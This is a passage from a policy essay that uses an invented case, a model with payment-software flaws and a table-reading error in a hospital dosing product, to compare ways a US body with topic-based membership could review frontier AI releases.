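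Sector regulators might handle each half of the case well and still let the release go ahead. Treasury officials would warn the banks, as they did in April, and the FDA would press the maker to fix its product. The Commerce Department could try export controls again, but in June their legal basis was doubtful and they applied only to foreign users. Nobody would ask whether the model makes the same mistake with tables in loan papers, because the FDA doesn't look at loans and the bank supervisors would never see the report about the doses.

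Under Hassabis's plan, a body with good testers would very likely find the payment flaws even if the developer had missed them. But as long as submission is voluntary, the developer could ignore the body's advice and release the model anyway. The board would also have a conflict of interest if it included the developer's rivals, which fund the body and would gain from a delay. The tests wouldn't cover the doses unless someone had added them.

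How well the council does depends on who has a seat. If the Department of Health and Human Services is a member, and its FDA hears about the doses in time, the council may do as well as any of the others, because the relevant agencies would all be members. The same council would be poorly placed to respond a month later if the model damaged a power station and the energy department had no seat. Warner's daily fines wouldn't stop the release either, because they punish a developer for failing to hand over its model, and this developer has handed it over.

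### The rules a variable-composition body would need

A body whose membership changes by topic could handle the case only with rules its founders wrote beforehand. Some of these rules already exist at real bodies, and others are hypothetical.

| Rule | What it would require | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Core members | The government's model testers, the cybersecurity agency CISA and a consumer protection agency attend every case | Real in form, since the FDA's digital health committee has a permanent core. The choice of these three is supposition |
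| Trigger for adding a member | A test result or incident report concerns a regulator's field | Partly real. The Agriculture Department joins CFIUS when a purchase involves farming. Using test results as the trigger is supposition |
| Who decides on an addition | The chair, in coordination with the regulator concerned | Real, from the same rule at CFIUS |
| Right to demand a seat | If the chair refuses, a regulator that gives written reasons joins within two days anyway | Supposition. The Agriculture Department has a say in whether it joins but cannot insist |
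| Named lead | One agency keeps the case until it closes and tells the others before it does anything important | Real, from CFIUS |
| Written record | The body records who attended, whom the chair left out and why, and publishes this once it is safe | Partly real. The Financial Stability Oversight Council publishes minutes. Explaining absences is supposition |
| Fast reports that name the model | Makers of products report dangerous faults within two days and say which model they use | Supposition. California gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report serious incidents |
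| Power to delay | The lead can postpone a release for 30 days, and the developer can go to court | Supposition, though the Senate draft would let the government block a model |

The right to demand a seat is the boldest of these rules and the easiest to abuse, because agencies like to be included. It would help if the seat lasted only as long as the case and the new member voted only on the part that concerns its field. The second limit also follows from the voting calculation, in which a joint meeting did much better when each group of experts decided its own half.

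### The same case under those rules

On day 1, the developer has to tell the body's secretariat about the payment flaws. The secretariat sends every sector regulator a short notice that a case about payment software has opened, without technical details that could help an attacker. The chair adds the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and names the model testers as lead, because the question is whether to release the model. CISA starts getting the flaws repaired. No health official is present, since none is needed yet.

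On day 5, the pharmacist calls the maker of the hospital product, which has until day 7 to report the fault and name the model. The secretariat sees that the open case involves the same model and tells the FDA. The chair thinks a hospital matter doesn't belong in a case about card payments and proposes to treat the doses separately. The FDA disagrees, gives its reasons in writing and has a seat by day 9. The chair's refusal and the FDA's reasons are now on record, which may make the next chair slower to refuse.

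The body then meets as a joint configuration. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury judge the payment flaws, and the FDA judges the doses. When the FDA's specialists explain that the model picks figures from the wrong row of a table, a bank supervisor may realise that loan papers are full of tables and ask banks that are trying out the model to check those tables. The supervisor might miss the connection, but would not hear the explanation at all if each regulator worked on its own part.

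The members would probably disagree about the delay. The Treasury might want payment companies to have the model immediately so they can find and repair the flaws, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners in April. The FDA would want to keep it out of hospitals until the developer fixed the fault. The lead agency could satisfy both by postponing the general release for 30 days, letting the payment companies use the model under supervision, and asking the FDA to have the hospital product return to its previous model. The head of the lead agency signs the order and answers to Congress for it, and the FDA is responsible for the doses.

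Even then, if the same error appeared in a power company's maintenance records and nobody noticed it, no report would reach the secretariat and no energy official would join. Postponing the release also doesn't remove the model from the developer's own computers. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they have released, sometimes with fewer safeguards. And getting confidential reports to a dozen regulators takes a secure channel. Narayan suggests that American states could share developers' safety reports with one another on an existing platform for financial regulators, which would be quicker than building a new one.

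The invented case also favors the variable-composition body, because two separate problems appear within a week, each clearly belongs to one regulator, and more than three weeks remain to act. Without the rule on fast reports, the FDA would learn about the doses on day 35, and the variable-composition body would do no better than a single regulator. With that rule, a single regulator would also hear about the doses on day 7 and could ask the FDA for advice. It might even decide faster, because it would not have to argue about who attends. But it could choose not to ask the FDA, or ignore the answer, whereas the variable-composition body would have to admit the FDA and let it decide the question about the doses.
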